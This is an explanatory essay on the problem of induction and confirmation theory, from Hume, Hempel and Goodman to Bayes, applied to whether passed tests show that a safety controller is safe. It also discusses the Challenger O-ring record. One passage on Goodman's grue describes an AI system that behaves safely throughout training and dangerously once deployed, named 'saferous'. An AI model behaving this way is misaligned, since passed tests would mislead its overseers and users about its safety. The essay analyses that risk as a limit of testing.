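# Induction and the Confirmation of Safety from Passed Tests

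## What a passed test is asked to show

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Someone who has often found a certain kind of bread nourishing expects the next loaf to be nourishing too, and may conclude that such bread is nourishing in general. Safety testing also relies on induction. Engineers see a device behave well in a number of trials and draw a conclusion about trials that nobody has run. Philosophers have disputed the basis for this kind of inference since the eighteenth century, and statisticians have worked out how strongly a given number of trials supports the conclusion under stated assumptions.

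One example is a shutdown controller in a chemical plant, a small computer that reads the pressure in a reactor and cuts the heating when the pressure exceeds a limit. In each test, engineers feed the controller a signal of rising pressure and check whether it cuts the heating within two seconds. A pass is one test in which the object behaved safely by the test's definition. This controller has passed all 1,000 of its tests.

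### Three conclusions from one record

"The tests show that it is safe" can mean several things. People who look at the 1,000 passes tend to draw one of these conclusions, often without saying which:

- The next-case claim: the controller will act safely the next time the pressure passes the limit.
- The rate claim: the controller fails in less than a stated fraction of cases, say one in 500.
- The universal claim: the controller behaves safely in every case of a stated kind, including all future ones.

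The universal claim entails the other two, but neither of them entails it. A controller that fails once in 10,000 cases easily satisfies the rate claim but may still fail tomorrow. A technician about to work beside the reactor cares about the next case. An insurer covering 2,000 such plants cares about the rate. If each plant calls on its controller once a year, and each controller independently fails once in 10,000 calls, the chance of at least one failure among them in a year is about 18%. A manager who wants to remove the relief valve because the controller makes it redundant is relying on the universal claim or something close to it.

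Evidence bears on these claims in different ways. If the controller fails to act safely in even one case of the stated kind, it follows deductively that the universal claim is false. No finite number of passes proves the claim, because a controller that passes 1,000 tests could still fail the next. Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry. Refutation is a little less clean in practice, because someone has to establish that the failure was real and that the case was of the stated kind, and a team with a deadline may prefer to attribute the failure to the test bench.

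The rate claim differs in that a single failure does not refute it. Hans Reichenbach used a die to illustrate this in *Probability and Induction* (1938). The chance of throwing more than a one is 5/6. A single throw does not settle whether that figure is right, because a one could come up even if it is, and a higher number could come up even if the true chance were 1/6. Only a series of throws provides much evidence, and even a long series never settles the question completely. One observation does settle the next-case claim, but only after the case has occurred, when the claim is no longer a prediction.

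Passes cannot prove a universal claim, even when engineers test every possible combination of inputs. Suppose that a controller has three on-off inputs and no memory. It can meet only eight combinations of inputs, and engineers can test all eight, but they learn how it responds only on the days when they run the tests. To say anything about next year, they must still assume that the controller will respond to the same inputs in the same way.

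### Hume's argument

David Hume challenged that assumption in the best-known argument about induction. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, he asked what reasoning leads people from past experience to expectations about the future. His example was bread. People can see its colour and feel its weight, but they cannot perceive what makes it nourishing, which Hume called its "secret powers". Applied to the controller, the argument runs as follows.

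1. The record and the prediction are different propositions. "The controller cut the heating in every test" does not mean "it will cut the heating next time", and a person can accept the one and deny the other without contradiction. Something has to connect them.
2. The connection is an assumption that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Later writers call this the Uniformity Principle.
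3. The assumption is not a truth of logic. Hume invited his readers to imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. They can do so easily. What people can distinctly conceive contains no contradiction, and a purely logical proof can exclude only contradictions.
4. Experience cannot support the assumption without a circle. That nature has been uniform so far is a fact about the past. Anyone who extends it to the future has already assumed that the future will resemble the past.
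5. Logical proof and argument from experience are the only kinds of argument available, so there is no argument for the assumption.

In *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leah Henderson points out that a sceptical conclusion needs the further premise that an inference is unjustified if no chain of reasoning supports it. Scholars disagree over whether Hume held this. Don Garrett and David Owen read Hume as making a psychological claim about what leads people to infer the future from the past. Hume himself attributed this inference to custom, or habit.

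An engineer defending the 1,000 passes can enter the circle without noticing, by replying that controllers which did well in such tests have nearly always done well in service. This is useful to know, but it is another record of the past, and it helps with the next controller only if the pattern continues. Some philosophers think the circle is harmless because the engineer uses induction as a rule and does not assume the conclusion as a premise. But absurd rules can support themselves in the same way. Counterinduction, the rule of expecting observed patterns to break, has mostly failed so far, so by its own reasoning it should mostly succeed from now on. David Papineau, who defends the inductive argument for induction, concedes that it will not persuade a sceptic. Its defenders value it as a check that people's beliefs about induction are consistent.

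A more productive objection is that no single Uniformity Principle exists. The future resembles the past in some respects and not in others. A person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far has no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one, and Nelson Goodman's invented property "grue" later made the same difficulty much sharper. Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and John Norton have each argued that every inductive inference depends on its own specific factual assumption. For the controller, these would be that its relay does not wear out, that nobody alters its software, and that real pressure signals look like the ones on the test bench. Engineers can investigate each of these, but only through further inductions with their own assumptions, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. Philosophers dispute whether a regress is any better than a circle. For judging a safety record it surely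 is, because a technician can look for a worn relay, whereas nobody can do anything about whether nature is uniform.

Hume's argument implies that none of the three claims can be guaranteed without circular reasoning, not even the modest one about the next case. "Will probably work tomorrow" is a weaker conclusion than "never fails," but it still goes beyond the observed cases.

Hume's argument does not imply that all predictions are equally good. He wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, and that as an agent he was quite satisfied; he was asking what the inference is founded on. To conclude that a controller with 1,000 passes is no more likely to work than one with 400 failures in 1,000 tests is to make another claim about the future, which Hume's argument does not support. The argument applies equally to the controller, the relief valve and tomorrow's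 sunrise, so doubting this controller in particular requires a reason specific to it.

### Two replies

Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show an inductive conclusion to be true, or even probable, without circular reasoning, but he denied that a justification of induction has to show this. A physician may not know whether an operation will save a patient, but if she knows that it will work if anything can, she has reason enough to operate. Reichenbach took the aim of induction to be finding the value towards which a relative frequency settles in the long run. His rule was to assume that the frequency observed so far will roughly persist, and to correct the figure as new cases arrive. If there is a limiting value, the rule must eventually come close to it and stay close. If there is none, no method can find it. He therefore called the observed frequency a "blind posit", the best available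 wager, but one of unknown quality. The main weakness of the argument is that it only covers what happens eventually. Reichenbach admitted that a series might converge too late for any human being to notice, and that countless other rules converge to the same limit. One such rule subtracts 500 divided by the number of tests from the observed frequency of safe cases. After 1,000 straight passes it gives a frequency of 50%, and after a million, 99.95%. Reichenbach preferred his own rule as the simplest and least risky choice, but his argument gives the plant's owner no reason to think that 1,000 tests are enough.

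In 1952, P. F. Strawson argued that the demand for a general justification of induction was confused. People can ask whether a particular belief about the controller is reasonable, and they answer by looking at how many favourable cases there were and how varied the circumstances were. On his account, "being reasonable" means proportioning belief to evidence of this sort. Asking whether induction as a whole is reasonable would then be like asking whether the law of the land is legal. The usual objection, which Henderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in Laurence BonJour's words, is that conforming to accepted standards does not in itself give anyone a reason to expect a true conclusion. Sober describes the resulting position as one in which inductive methods count as entirely rational, although their users can offer no good reason to expect mostly true beliefs from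 them. Strawson granted that whether induction will go on succeeding is a separate, factual question. That is the question that matters to a safety engineer, because the reactor may still overheat after a test programme that meets every professional standard.

So neither reply restores the guarantee. Both leave people free to reason inductively and to argue about which inductions are better. To do that, people need a way to say how strongly evidence supports a claim.

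### Raising a probability and making it high

The phrase "partial confirmation", common in reports on tests, can mean two different things. Rudolf Carnap separated them in the 1962 edition of his *Logical Foundations of Probability*, in a passage Branden Fitelson quotes in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*. Carnap used "firmness" for how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence, and "increase in firmness" for how much the evidence has raised that probability. Fitelson adds that Carnap tended to slip between the two in his early work.

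Evidence can raise the probability of a claim without making the claim highly probable. In one of Fitelson's examples, somebody draws a card at random from an ordinary pack and reports that it is either a ten or a jack. Before the report, the probability that it was a face card was 12 in 52, or about 23%. Four of the eight tens and jacks are face cards, so the report more than doubles the probability, but only to 50%. A claim can also remain highly probable when the newest evidence counts against it, as it would if a worrying inspection lowered the probability that a controller is sound from 99% to 95%.

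Here, evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability, even slightly, and a claim is well supported if its probability is high. "The tests confirmed that the controller never fails" therefore means only that the tests made that claim more probable, which is very often true. Readers who take it to mean that the claim is well supported may be inferring more than the tests justify.

### Bayes' rule

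The standard tool for calculating such changes is Bayes' rule, which goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes, published after his death in 1764. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is taken into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H) is the prior, P(H | E) is the posterior, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To compare H with a rival, one divides the probability of the evidence under H by its probability under the rival. The result is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. A ratio above 1 favours H, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and at exactly 1 the evidence does not discriminate between them. Fitelson argues that the logarithm of this ratio, with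 H set against its own denial, is the best of the historically proposed measures of how much evidence supports a hypothesis.

Suppose the controller either never fails in cases of the stated kind or has a fault that makes it fail at random in one case out of 1,000. Suppose also that similar controllers have often had such faults, so the engineers give "never fails" a prior of 10%. If the controller never fails, it was certain to pass all 1,000 tests. If it has the fault, the probability of 1,000 straight passes is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.37, or about 2.7. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are about 2.7 to 9, and the posterior probability that the controller never fails is about 23%.

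The tests have confirmed the universal claim by more than doubling its probability, but it is still probably false. The probability of safe behaviour in the next case was already 99.91% before any test, because even the faulty controller nearly always works, and after 1,000 passes it is 99.92%. The next-case claim is therefore very well supported, but almost none of that support comes from the tests.

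The figures depend heavily on the rival hypothesis. If the suspected fault caused one failure in 100 cases, 1,000 straight passes would be very unlikely with the fault present. The likelihood ratio would exceed 23,000, and the posterior for "never fails" would be above 99.9%. If the tests could not detect the fault at all, the likelihood ratio would be 1, even after a million passes.

Bayes' rule also partly answers a puzzle that Hume raised in passing. He observed that people draw a much firmer conclusion from a hundred instances than from one, although each of the hundred is no different from the one, and he could not find the reasoning that would explain this. In the calculation above, each pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.001, so a single pass barely changes the odds, but 1,000 passes multiply them by about 2.7.

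This does not get around Hume's main argument. The multiplication assumes that a faulty controller fails at the same rate in the tests and afterwards, and it needs a prior. As Henderson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers have given up looking for a prior determined by reason alone. The assumption of uniformity is now part of the choice of prior and model, where people can at least see and debate it.

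The earliest system Carnap tried shows how much the prior contributes. He gave every complete description of the world the same probability. If the controller either acts safely or fails on each of 1,001 occasions, every possible sequence of results is equally probable. After 1,000 passes, only two sequences remain, one ending in a pass and one in a failure, and they are still equally probable. The chance of safe behaviour on the last occasion is therefore 50%, just as it was before the first test. Carnap rejected the system because anyone who adopted it would never learn from experience.

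Yet each of those 1,000 passes doubled the probability that the controller acts safely on all 1,001 occasions, raising it from nearly zero to one half. Each pass therefore confirmed the universal claim in Carnap's sense of increasing its probability. But the passes did this only by ruling out sequences in which a tested case was a failure, so the untested case remained as uncertain as it was at the start.

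## Hempel on what counts as a confirming instance

In Carnap's rejected system, 1,000 instances of the universal claim gave no reason to expect a pass next time. It is therefore not obvious how much an instance supports a general claim, or even what counts as an instance. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, the philosopher Carl Gustav Hempel (1945) looked for an answer as exact as the rules of deductive logic. He would not rely on a feeling of conviction, which varies from person to person and is often misleading.

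### Nicod's criterion and the ravens

Hempel began with a rule from the French philosopher Jean Nicod that he thought most people followed without stating. For a law of the form "all A are B", an A that is B confirms the law and an A that is not B disconfirms it. Hempel added that anything that is not an A is neutral. A black raven confirms "all ravens are black", a white raven disconfirms it, and a shoe of any colour has no bearing. Fitelson's *The Paradox of Confirmation* (2006) states the confirming half of the rule for any object and any two properties, and this generality causes many of the problems that follow.

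The universal claim about the controller has the same form. A hazardous demand occurs when the pressure passes the limit, and the controller handles it safely if it cuts the heating in time. If an engineer divides the controller's working life into minutes, the claim becomes "every minute with a hazardous demand is a minute in which the controller cuts the heating in time".

Under Nicod's criterion, whether an object confirms a claim depends on how the claim is worded. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", since both exclude only ravens of other colours. Yet a black raven confirms the first wording and is neutral towards the second, while a green leaf does the reverse. Hempel also found an equivalent wording that no object could confirm: "anything that is a raven and not black is both a raven and not a raven".

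Hempel concluded that any definition of confirmation must meet the equivalence condition: whatever confirms a sentence also confirms every logically equivalent sentence. Otherwise a scientist could be entitled to base a prediction on one wording of a law but not on another, even though the prediction follows from both.

Hempel still thought that an A that is B is enough to confirm "all A are B", even if other things can confirm it too. Together with the equivalence condition, this produces the raven paradox:

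1. A green leaf is neither black nor a raven, so it confirms "everything that is not black is not a raven".
2. That sentence is equivalent to "all ravens are black".
3. The green leaf therefore confirms that all ravens are black.

Hempel reworded the claim once more and showed that everything except a non-black raven confirms it. Goodman later wrote of the "prospects for indoor ornithology", meaning the idea of testing claims about birds without going outside to look at any. The table shows the same reasoning for the controller.

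| Raven case | Controller case | Nicod: "all ravens are black" | Nicod: "all non-black things are non-ravens" | Hempel: either wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black raven | Demand, heating cut | Confirms | Neutral | Confirms |
| Non-black raven | Demand, heating not cut | Disconfirms | Disconfirms | Disconfirms |
| Black non-raven | No demand, heating cut | Neutral | Neutral | Confirms |
| Non-black non-raven | No demand, heating not cut | Neutral | Confirms | Confirms |

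A controller that faces a single one-minute demand each year, and never cuts the heating without reason, spends the other 525,599 minutes in the state described by the last row. If Hempel was right, each of those minutes confirms that the controller handles every demand safely.

If the claim is true, no minute in which the heating stays on contains a demand, so the claim also concerns quiet minutes. One might reply that it is only about demands, but Hempel rejected this reply because people also apply general claims to cases whose nature they do not yet know. A chemist who believes that all sodium salts burn yellow can hold an unknown substance in a flame, see no yellow, and infer that it contains no sodium salt. Someone who trusts the controller can likewise infer from its inaction that the pressure stayed below the limit.

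Hempel therefore accepted the strange conclusion and called the appearance of paradox a psychological illusion. Suppose a chemist holds a piece of pure ice in a colourless flame and the flame does not turn yellow. This hardly seems to support the claim that sodium salts turn a flame yellow, because everyone already knows that ice contains none, and either colour of flame would have been compatible with the claim. If the chemist does not know what the substance is, and learns only after the flame test that it contains no sodium salt, the same result does seem to support the claim. Hempel attributed the difference to knowledge that people bring in from outside the evidence. To judge what the evidence alone confirms, they have to adopt the "methodological fiction" that they know nothing else relevant.

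### The satisfaction criterion

Before proposing a definition of his own, Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, set out further conditions that it should meet:

- Entailment condition: an observation report confirms every sentence that it logically entails.
- Consequence condition: a report that confirms every sentence in a set also confirms whatever follows from that set. The equivalence condition is a special case.
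- Consistency condition: a report that does not contradict itself is compatible with all the hypotheses it confirms, taken together. It therefore cannot confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other.

Hempel refused to add the converse of the consequence condition, under which a report that confirms a claim would also confirm any stronger claim that entails it. Suppose a technician reports that the controller passed Monday's test. The report confirms itself, by the entailment condition. Under the converse condition, it would also confirm the stronger claim that the controller passed Monday's test and the relief valve is sound. The consequence condition would then let it confirm that the relief valve is sound, and the same reasoning would let any report confirm any claim.

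The conditions Hempel kept do not all hold if confirming a claim means raising its probability. In Carnap's rejected system, a pass confirmed the claim about all 1,001 occasions but not the claim about the last one, which follows from it, so the consequence condition fails. The consistency condition also fails. If the rival hypothesis is that the controller fails in one case out of 100, 1,000 straight passes can raise the probability of both "never fails" and "fails once in 10,000 cases", although these contradict each other. Hempel himself discussed a similar objection, that one set of measurements can fit several incompatible curves. In a 1965 postscript, he admitted that the consistency condition might be too strong (Sprenger 2020, *Hempel and Confirmation Theory*).

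Hempel's own definition, the satisfaction criterion, uses a concept he called development. The development of a hypothesis for a finite set of objects is what the hypothesis would amount to if only those objects existed. A report directly confirms a hypothesis if it entails the hypothesis's development for the objects mentioned in the report. The report also confirms whatever follows from the hypotheses it directly confirms.

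Suppose that the controller's log covers three minutes:

- Minute 1: there was a demand, and the controller cut the heating in time.
- Minute 2: there was no demand, and the controller did not cut the heating.
- Minute 3: there was no demand, but the controller cut the heating anyway.

If D stands for "had a demand" and C for "the controller cut the heating in time", the development of the universal claim for these minutes is

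(D1 → C1) and (D2 → C2) and (D3 → C3)

The arrow means "if … then", and a sentence of this form is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. D1 → C1 is true because the controller cut the heating. The other two are true because there was no demand. The log therefore entails the development and confirms the claim. It would still do so if minute 1 were deleted, leaving a log with no demands.

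If minute 3 had contained a demand that the controller missed, the log would have disconfirmed the claim. If that minute had contained a demand whose outcome the recorder lost, the log would have been neutral, because it would no longer have entailed D3 → C3. Under this severe rule, one lost result makes a log neutral even if the log also lists 1,000 handled demands. A probability calculation would not discard those 1,000 results.

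Hempel's criterion handles more kinds of claim than Nicod's. For two people, Anna and Ben, the development of "everybody likes somebody" is "Anna likes Anna or Ben, and Ben likes Anna or Ben", and a report that entails this confirms the claim. The criterion also extends to objects that nobody has examined. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), the report of one white swan confirms that a further object will be white if it is a swan. The log of a single handled demand would likewise confirm that the controller will handle the next one, but the criterion does not measure how strongly, so it does not distinguish 1,000 handled demands from one.

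### How much a quiet minute adds

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum had already proposed in 1940 that a non-black non-raven does confirm that all ravens are black, but by less than a black raven does, because there are far fewer ravens than non-black things. Hempel objected that such a count depends on how people divide up the world. Someone who divides it into regions of space and time finds infinitely many regions that contain a raven and infinitely many that contain something non-black. The controller's record has the same problem, since a quiet year could be one instance, 525,600 or more than 31 million, depending on whether the engineer counts years, minutes or seconds.

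The counting does no harm if we measure confirmation by likelihood ratios. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the controller mishandles 1% of hazardous demands, and that both hypotheses imply the same fraction q of minutes with a demand. For simplicity, suppose also that the controller never cuts the heating without a demand. An engineer draws one minute at random from the entire record.

- The probability of drawing a handled demand is q if the universal claim is true and 0.99q if the rival is true. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.99, or about 1.01.
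- The probability of drawing a quiet minute is 1 − q on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1.
- The probability of drawing a mishandled demand is zero if the universal claim is true and 0.01q if the rival is true.

A hundred independent handled demands multiply the odds in favour of the universal claim by about 2.7, but a million minutes without a demand leave the odds unchanged. If a manufacturer advertises ten years without an accident and the controller met one demand in each of those years, the record contains ten relevant observations, which multiply the odds by only about 1.1. The quiet time shows that demands are rare at this plant, but it is no evidence about how the controller handles one. The rarity still matters to the plant's owner, because even a poor controller causes few accidents if it is rarely needed.

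The result changes if the engineer searches only the minutes in which the controller did not act, and uses a separate pressure gauge to check each one for a missed demand. If one minute in 1,000 contains a demand, the rival implies that about one in 100,000 of these inactive minutes contains a missed one. Finding no demand in an inactive minute therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.00001 in favour of the universal claim, and about 1,000 such checks support the claim as much as one handled demand does. The quiet minute is the same in both procedures, but finding one is more likely if the universal claim is true only when the engineer searches among inactive minutes.

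*Ravens and Probability Paradoxes* (2005), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, illustrates the general point with herrings. A red herring drawn from a collection of coloured things slightly confirms that there are no coloured ravens, because the draw could have produced one, but a red herring drawn from a bucket of herrings does not. The post adds that black ravens drawn from a collection of black things do not confirm that all ravens are black either. Similarly, in safety, an auditor who samples from a file labelled "successful shutdowns" will find a handled demand every time, however many demands the controller has missed. The sample is therefore no evidence about whether the controller misses demands, even though every entry satisfies Nicod's criterion.

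### A black crow as evidence against

An instance of a claim can also lower the claim's probability. The British statistician I. J. Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, imagined someone who knows they live in one of two worlds. One has 100 crows, all black, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. The person draws a bird at random from their world, and it is a black crow.

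The probability of drawing a black crow is 100 in 1,000,100 in the world where all crows are black, and 1,000 in 1,001,001 in the world with the white crow. Drawing a black crow therefore favours the world with the white crow by a factor of about 10. If the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, the draw lowers the probability that all crows are black from 50% to about 9%.

Good explained why this seems wrong by splitting the observation into two parts. Learning that a known crow is black can only favour "all crows are black", here by a factor of 1.001. But learning that a randomly drawn bird is a crow counts against the hypothesis by a factor of 10, because crows are more common in the world with the white crow. People who imagine checking the colour of a crow think only of the small favourable factor.

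Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, replied that this did not refute his assumption. He had claimed that the sentence "this is a crow and it is black" confirms the hypothesis when considered by itself. Good had added a great deal of information about the two worlds, and a larger body of evidence could obviously point the other way. Hempel was right that his assumption survives if the sentence is considered in isolation, but no one judges a safety record that way. Sprenger notes that Hempel also accepted Carnap's rule that people who apply an inductive argument should use all the evidence available to them. By that rule, a person who knows about the two worlds ought to conclude that there is probably a white crow.

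Hempel also pointed out in this reply that a black crow may have an albino sister, so the same bird can confirm or disconfirm "all crows are black" depending on how people describe it. This is why he treated descriptions, rather than objects, as evidence.

### Eroded seals on the Space Shuttle

The choice of description mattered before the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had escaped through it. On earlier flights, gas had eroded some O-rings or blown past them, but the shuttles had returned safely. NASA officials cited such flights as evidence that it was safe to fly again.

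In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the same flights had been warnings. The design did not allow for erosion, so an eroded ring meant that something was happening that nobody understood. The erosion varied from flight to flight and joint to joint, and no one could say why it should not be much worse next time. He compared the officials' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

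On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was built to carry, the design has failed and has no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing.

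Some invented figures show how the same flight can count for or against safety, depending on how it is described. Suppose that a ring erodes on one flight in 50 if the joint is sound and on one in three if it has a serious flaw, and that the flaw destroys the shuttle on one flight in 100, whether or not a ring has eroded. A flight described only as a safe return favours the sound joint by a factor of about 1.01. If the description also includes an eroded ring, the flight favours the flawed joint by a factor of more than 16, so recording only the safe return discards nearly all of the evidence.

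Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. For the main engines, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

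Safe returns could hardly have settled this disagreement. All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last had returned safely. The probability of such a record is about 79% if the chance of losing a shuttle is 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000, so the record favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3. Other evidence was much more informative. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, and Feynman considered 1 in 50 a reasonable rate for mature designs. He also pointed out that a vehicle with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure should produce a long string of perfect flights, whereas the shuttle had had near failures.

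The definition of a pass had also become more lenient. The main engines' turbine blades had cracked, and the US Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked blade as a failure. People in the shuttle programme argued that only a complete fracture should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that inspections might catch every crack before it became dangerous, but he asked how anyone knew that cracks always grow slowly enough. He thought much more highly of the shuttle's software checks, in which an independent group tried to find faults and treated any error as very serious, even though it had done no harm.

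Warnings are easier to recognise after an accident, and not every unexpected test result is a sign of danger. Feynman accepted that an anomaly might be harmless if people understood it completely. He objected that the officials did not completely understand the erosion and took the safe returns as a substitute for that understanding.

### What logical form leaves out

Such understanding plays no part in the satisfaction criterion, under which whether a report confirms a hypothesis depends only on their logical form. Good's crows, the eroded rings and Hempel's own example of the ice show how much depends on other information. Branden Fitelson and James Hawthorne observed, as Sprenger explains, that the criterion cannot reproduce Hempel's explanation of the ice example. If a report entails the development of a hypothesis, it still does so with further facts added to it. The report about the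 flame therefore still confirms the claim about sodium salts after the chemist adds that the substance was ice.

In other respects the criterion is too strict. A report can confirm a hypothesis only if the two share some vocabulary, apart from logical words such as "all" and "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of spots on a telescope image, which have served as evidence for Newton's law of gravitation although the law does not mention spots. Under the criterion, a test log that records only pressures and times likewise cannot confirm the hypothesis that no relay contact has corroded. Clark Glymour addressed this in 1980 by allowing extra assumptions to link the evidence to the hypothesis, such as an assumption about how a corroded contact would delay the shutdown. The conclusion then depends on whether those assumptions are true, which nobody can determine from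 the form of the sentences.

The criterion also doesn't distinguish between properties that people can reasonably expect to continue and properties that they cannot. It treats "black" like any other word that can replace it in the sentence, including "grue". Hempel credited Nelson Goodman with suggesting the idea behind the criterion, and Goodman later used "grue" to attack it.

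## Goodman on why the same passes support "safe until later"

Goodman first raised his objection in 1946 and gave it its best-known form in the book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He chose a future time, t, and defined two new colour words:

- An object is grue if people observe it before t and it is green, or if they do not observe it before t and it is blue.
- An object is bleen if people observe it before t and it is blue, or if they do not observe it before t and it is green.

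Let t be the start of 2036. Every emerald examined so far was examined before t and is green, so it is also grue. Suppose a jeweller's notes describe three green emeralds, all examined this year. The notes entail that all three are green and that all three are grue. Under Hempel's satisfaction criterion, they therefore confirm "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" in the same way. Through these claims, they also confirm both the prediction that any emerald first examined after t will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

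Strictly, the criterion still meets Hempel's consistency condition, but only because both generalisations would be true if there were no emeralds left to discover after t. The jeweller's notes also confirm that there are none left, because they record only emeralds that somebody saw before t.

Goodman concluded that the form of a sentence cannot determine whether its instances support it. "All copper conducts electricity" and "all men in this room are third sons" have the same form, but only the first is supported by its instances. Finding that one man in the room is a third son gives no reason to expect that the next man is one too. Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support the expectation of further instances. His "new riddle of induction" is to explain why green is projectible and grue is not. Hume had attributed induction to habit, but people form habits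 about only some of the regularities they meet, and Hume had not explained which.

### Safe now, unsafe later

The same construction works for the shutdown controller. Its response to a demand is "safe until later" if engineers examine the response before t and it is safe, or if they do not examine it before t and it is unsafe. All 1,000 passes were both safe and safe until later. If every response is safe until later, the controller leaves the heating on in every case that engineers do not examine before t.

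The problem remains even if we reject Hempel's criterion. Both hypotheses imply that the controller passes all 1,000 tests, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

On Goodman's original definition of grue, no stone changes colour, as Scorzato (2025) points out in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. A grue emerald that a miner first finds in 2040 would have been blue all along. Similarly, suppose that a factory has built 5,000 controllers and engineers have tested 1,000 of them. The rival claim could be that the other 4,000 have been defective since the day they were made, and that no controller changes at time t.

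The dividing line can also be any condition that holds throughout an AI system's training and stops holding once people use it. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) coined the word "saferous" for this more general version. A response is saferous if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. When developers train a system on safe responses, the same examples also train it on saferous ones.

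For the controller, the condition might be that the pressure rises by less than five bar a second. If the engineers only simulated slow rises, a controller that misses fast ones would pass every test and could later fail without any change to its program. Intel's early Pentium processors had a fault of this kind. They divided most pairs of numbers correctly, but a design error made them divide a few pairs slightly wrongly. The recall cost Intel $475 million in 1994. The riddle does not depend on a hidden clock, though some machines do contain something like one.

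### Why grue is hard to dismiss

Goodman argued that whether grue has to be defined with an "or" depends on which words one starts with. He was replying to many people's first reaction, which is that grue is not a genuine property because its definition joins two unrelated colours.

| Word | For someone who starts with green and blue | For someone who starts with grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Basic | Observed before t and grue, or not observed before t and bleen |
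| Blue | Basic | Observed before t and bleen, or not observed before t and grue |
| Grue | Observed before t and green, or not observed before t and blue | Basic |
| Bleen | Observed before t and blue, or not observed before t and green | Basic |

To a person who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", "green" would seem contrived. Anyone who replies that green really is the basic property assumes what is in dispute. The objection that grue refers to a date can be answered the same way, because in the right-hand column the definitions of green and blue mention t instead.

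Carnap responded in 1947 with a classification of properties. He suggested that a property is projectible if people can express it without naming any particular object, place or time, and not projectible if it only picks out a position. He left mixed cases for further study. But he assumed that the basic words of the language stand for simple properties, and a speaker who starts with grue and bleen would say the same of those two words.

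Richard Swinburne avoided the dispute about definitions by asking how people find out whether a word applies. A jeweller can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date or when anyone first saw it, but needs such information to tell that it is grue. Swinburne proposed that when two properties fit the evidence and lead to conflicting predictions, people should project the one they can recognise without knowing an object's position in space or time. Frank Jackson later asked instead whether the examined objects would still have had the property if nobody had examined them.

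Swinburne found a real difference between green and grue, but it is less clear why a fact about how people recognise colours should be a guide to the colour of undiscovered emeralds. A more practical defect for safety is that his proposal has to accept "safe when the pressure rises slowly, and otherwise unsafe" as a legitimate property, because it mentions no date, place or individual object and an engineer with a pressure gauge can check it anywhere. Carnap would also have to accept it, although it fits 1,000 slow tests just as well as "safe" does. Some sensible predictions, however, do mention a date, such as a pharmacist's prediction that a vaccine will remain effective until the end of June.

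### Entrenchment

Goodman's own answer relied on how people have used predicates in the past. People project a predicate when they adopt a generalisation that contains it after some cases have turned out favourably and none unfavourably, while others are still open. The more often they have done this, the better entrenched the predicate is. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a word picks out, so the French "vert" shares the record of "green".

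Goodman used this to eliminate rival projections:

1. Collect the generalisations that have at least one favourable case, no unfavourable case and some cases that nobody has examined.
2. Find those that make incompatible predictions about an unexamined case.
3. Where two conflict and one uses much better entrenched predicates, reject the other, unless a still better entrenched generalisation conflicts with the first.
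4. Where they are about equally entrenched, project neither until a new case separates them.

People have projected "green" for centuries but have never projected "grue", so Goodman's rule excludes "all emeralds are grue" and, for the same reason, "safe until later".

Goodman did not present this as a proof that the next emerald will be green. He thought people justify the rules of logic by checking them against inferences they accept, and correct individual inferences by checking them against the rules. In his view, rules of induction could be justified only in this way.

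One objection is that past success cannot explain why people should prefer the entrenched word. Before t, every correct prediction that an emerald would be green was also a correct prediction that it would be grue, so a community that had always projected "grue" would have been right just as often. Entrenchment therefore reflects only which word people happened to project.

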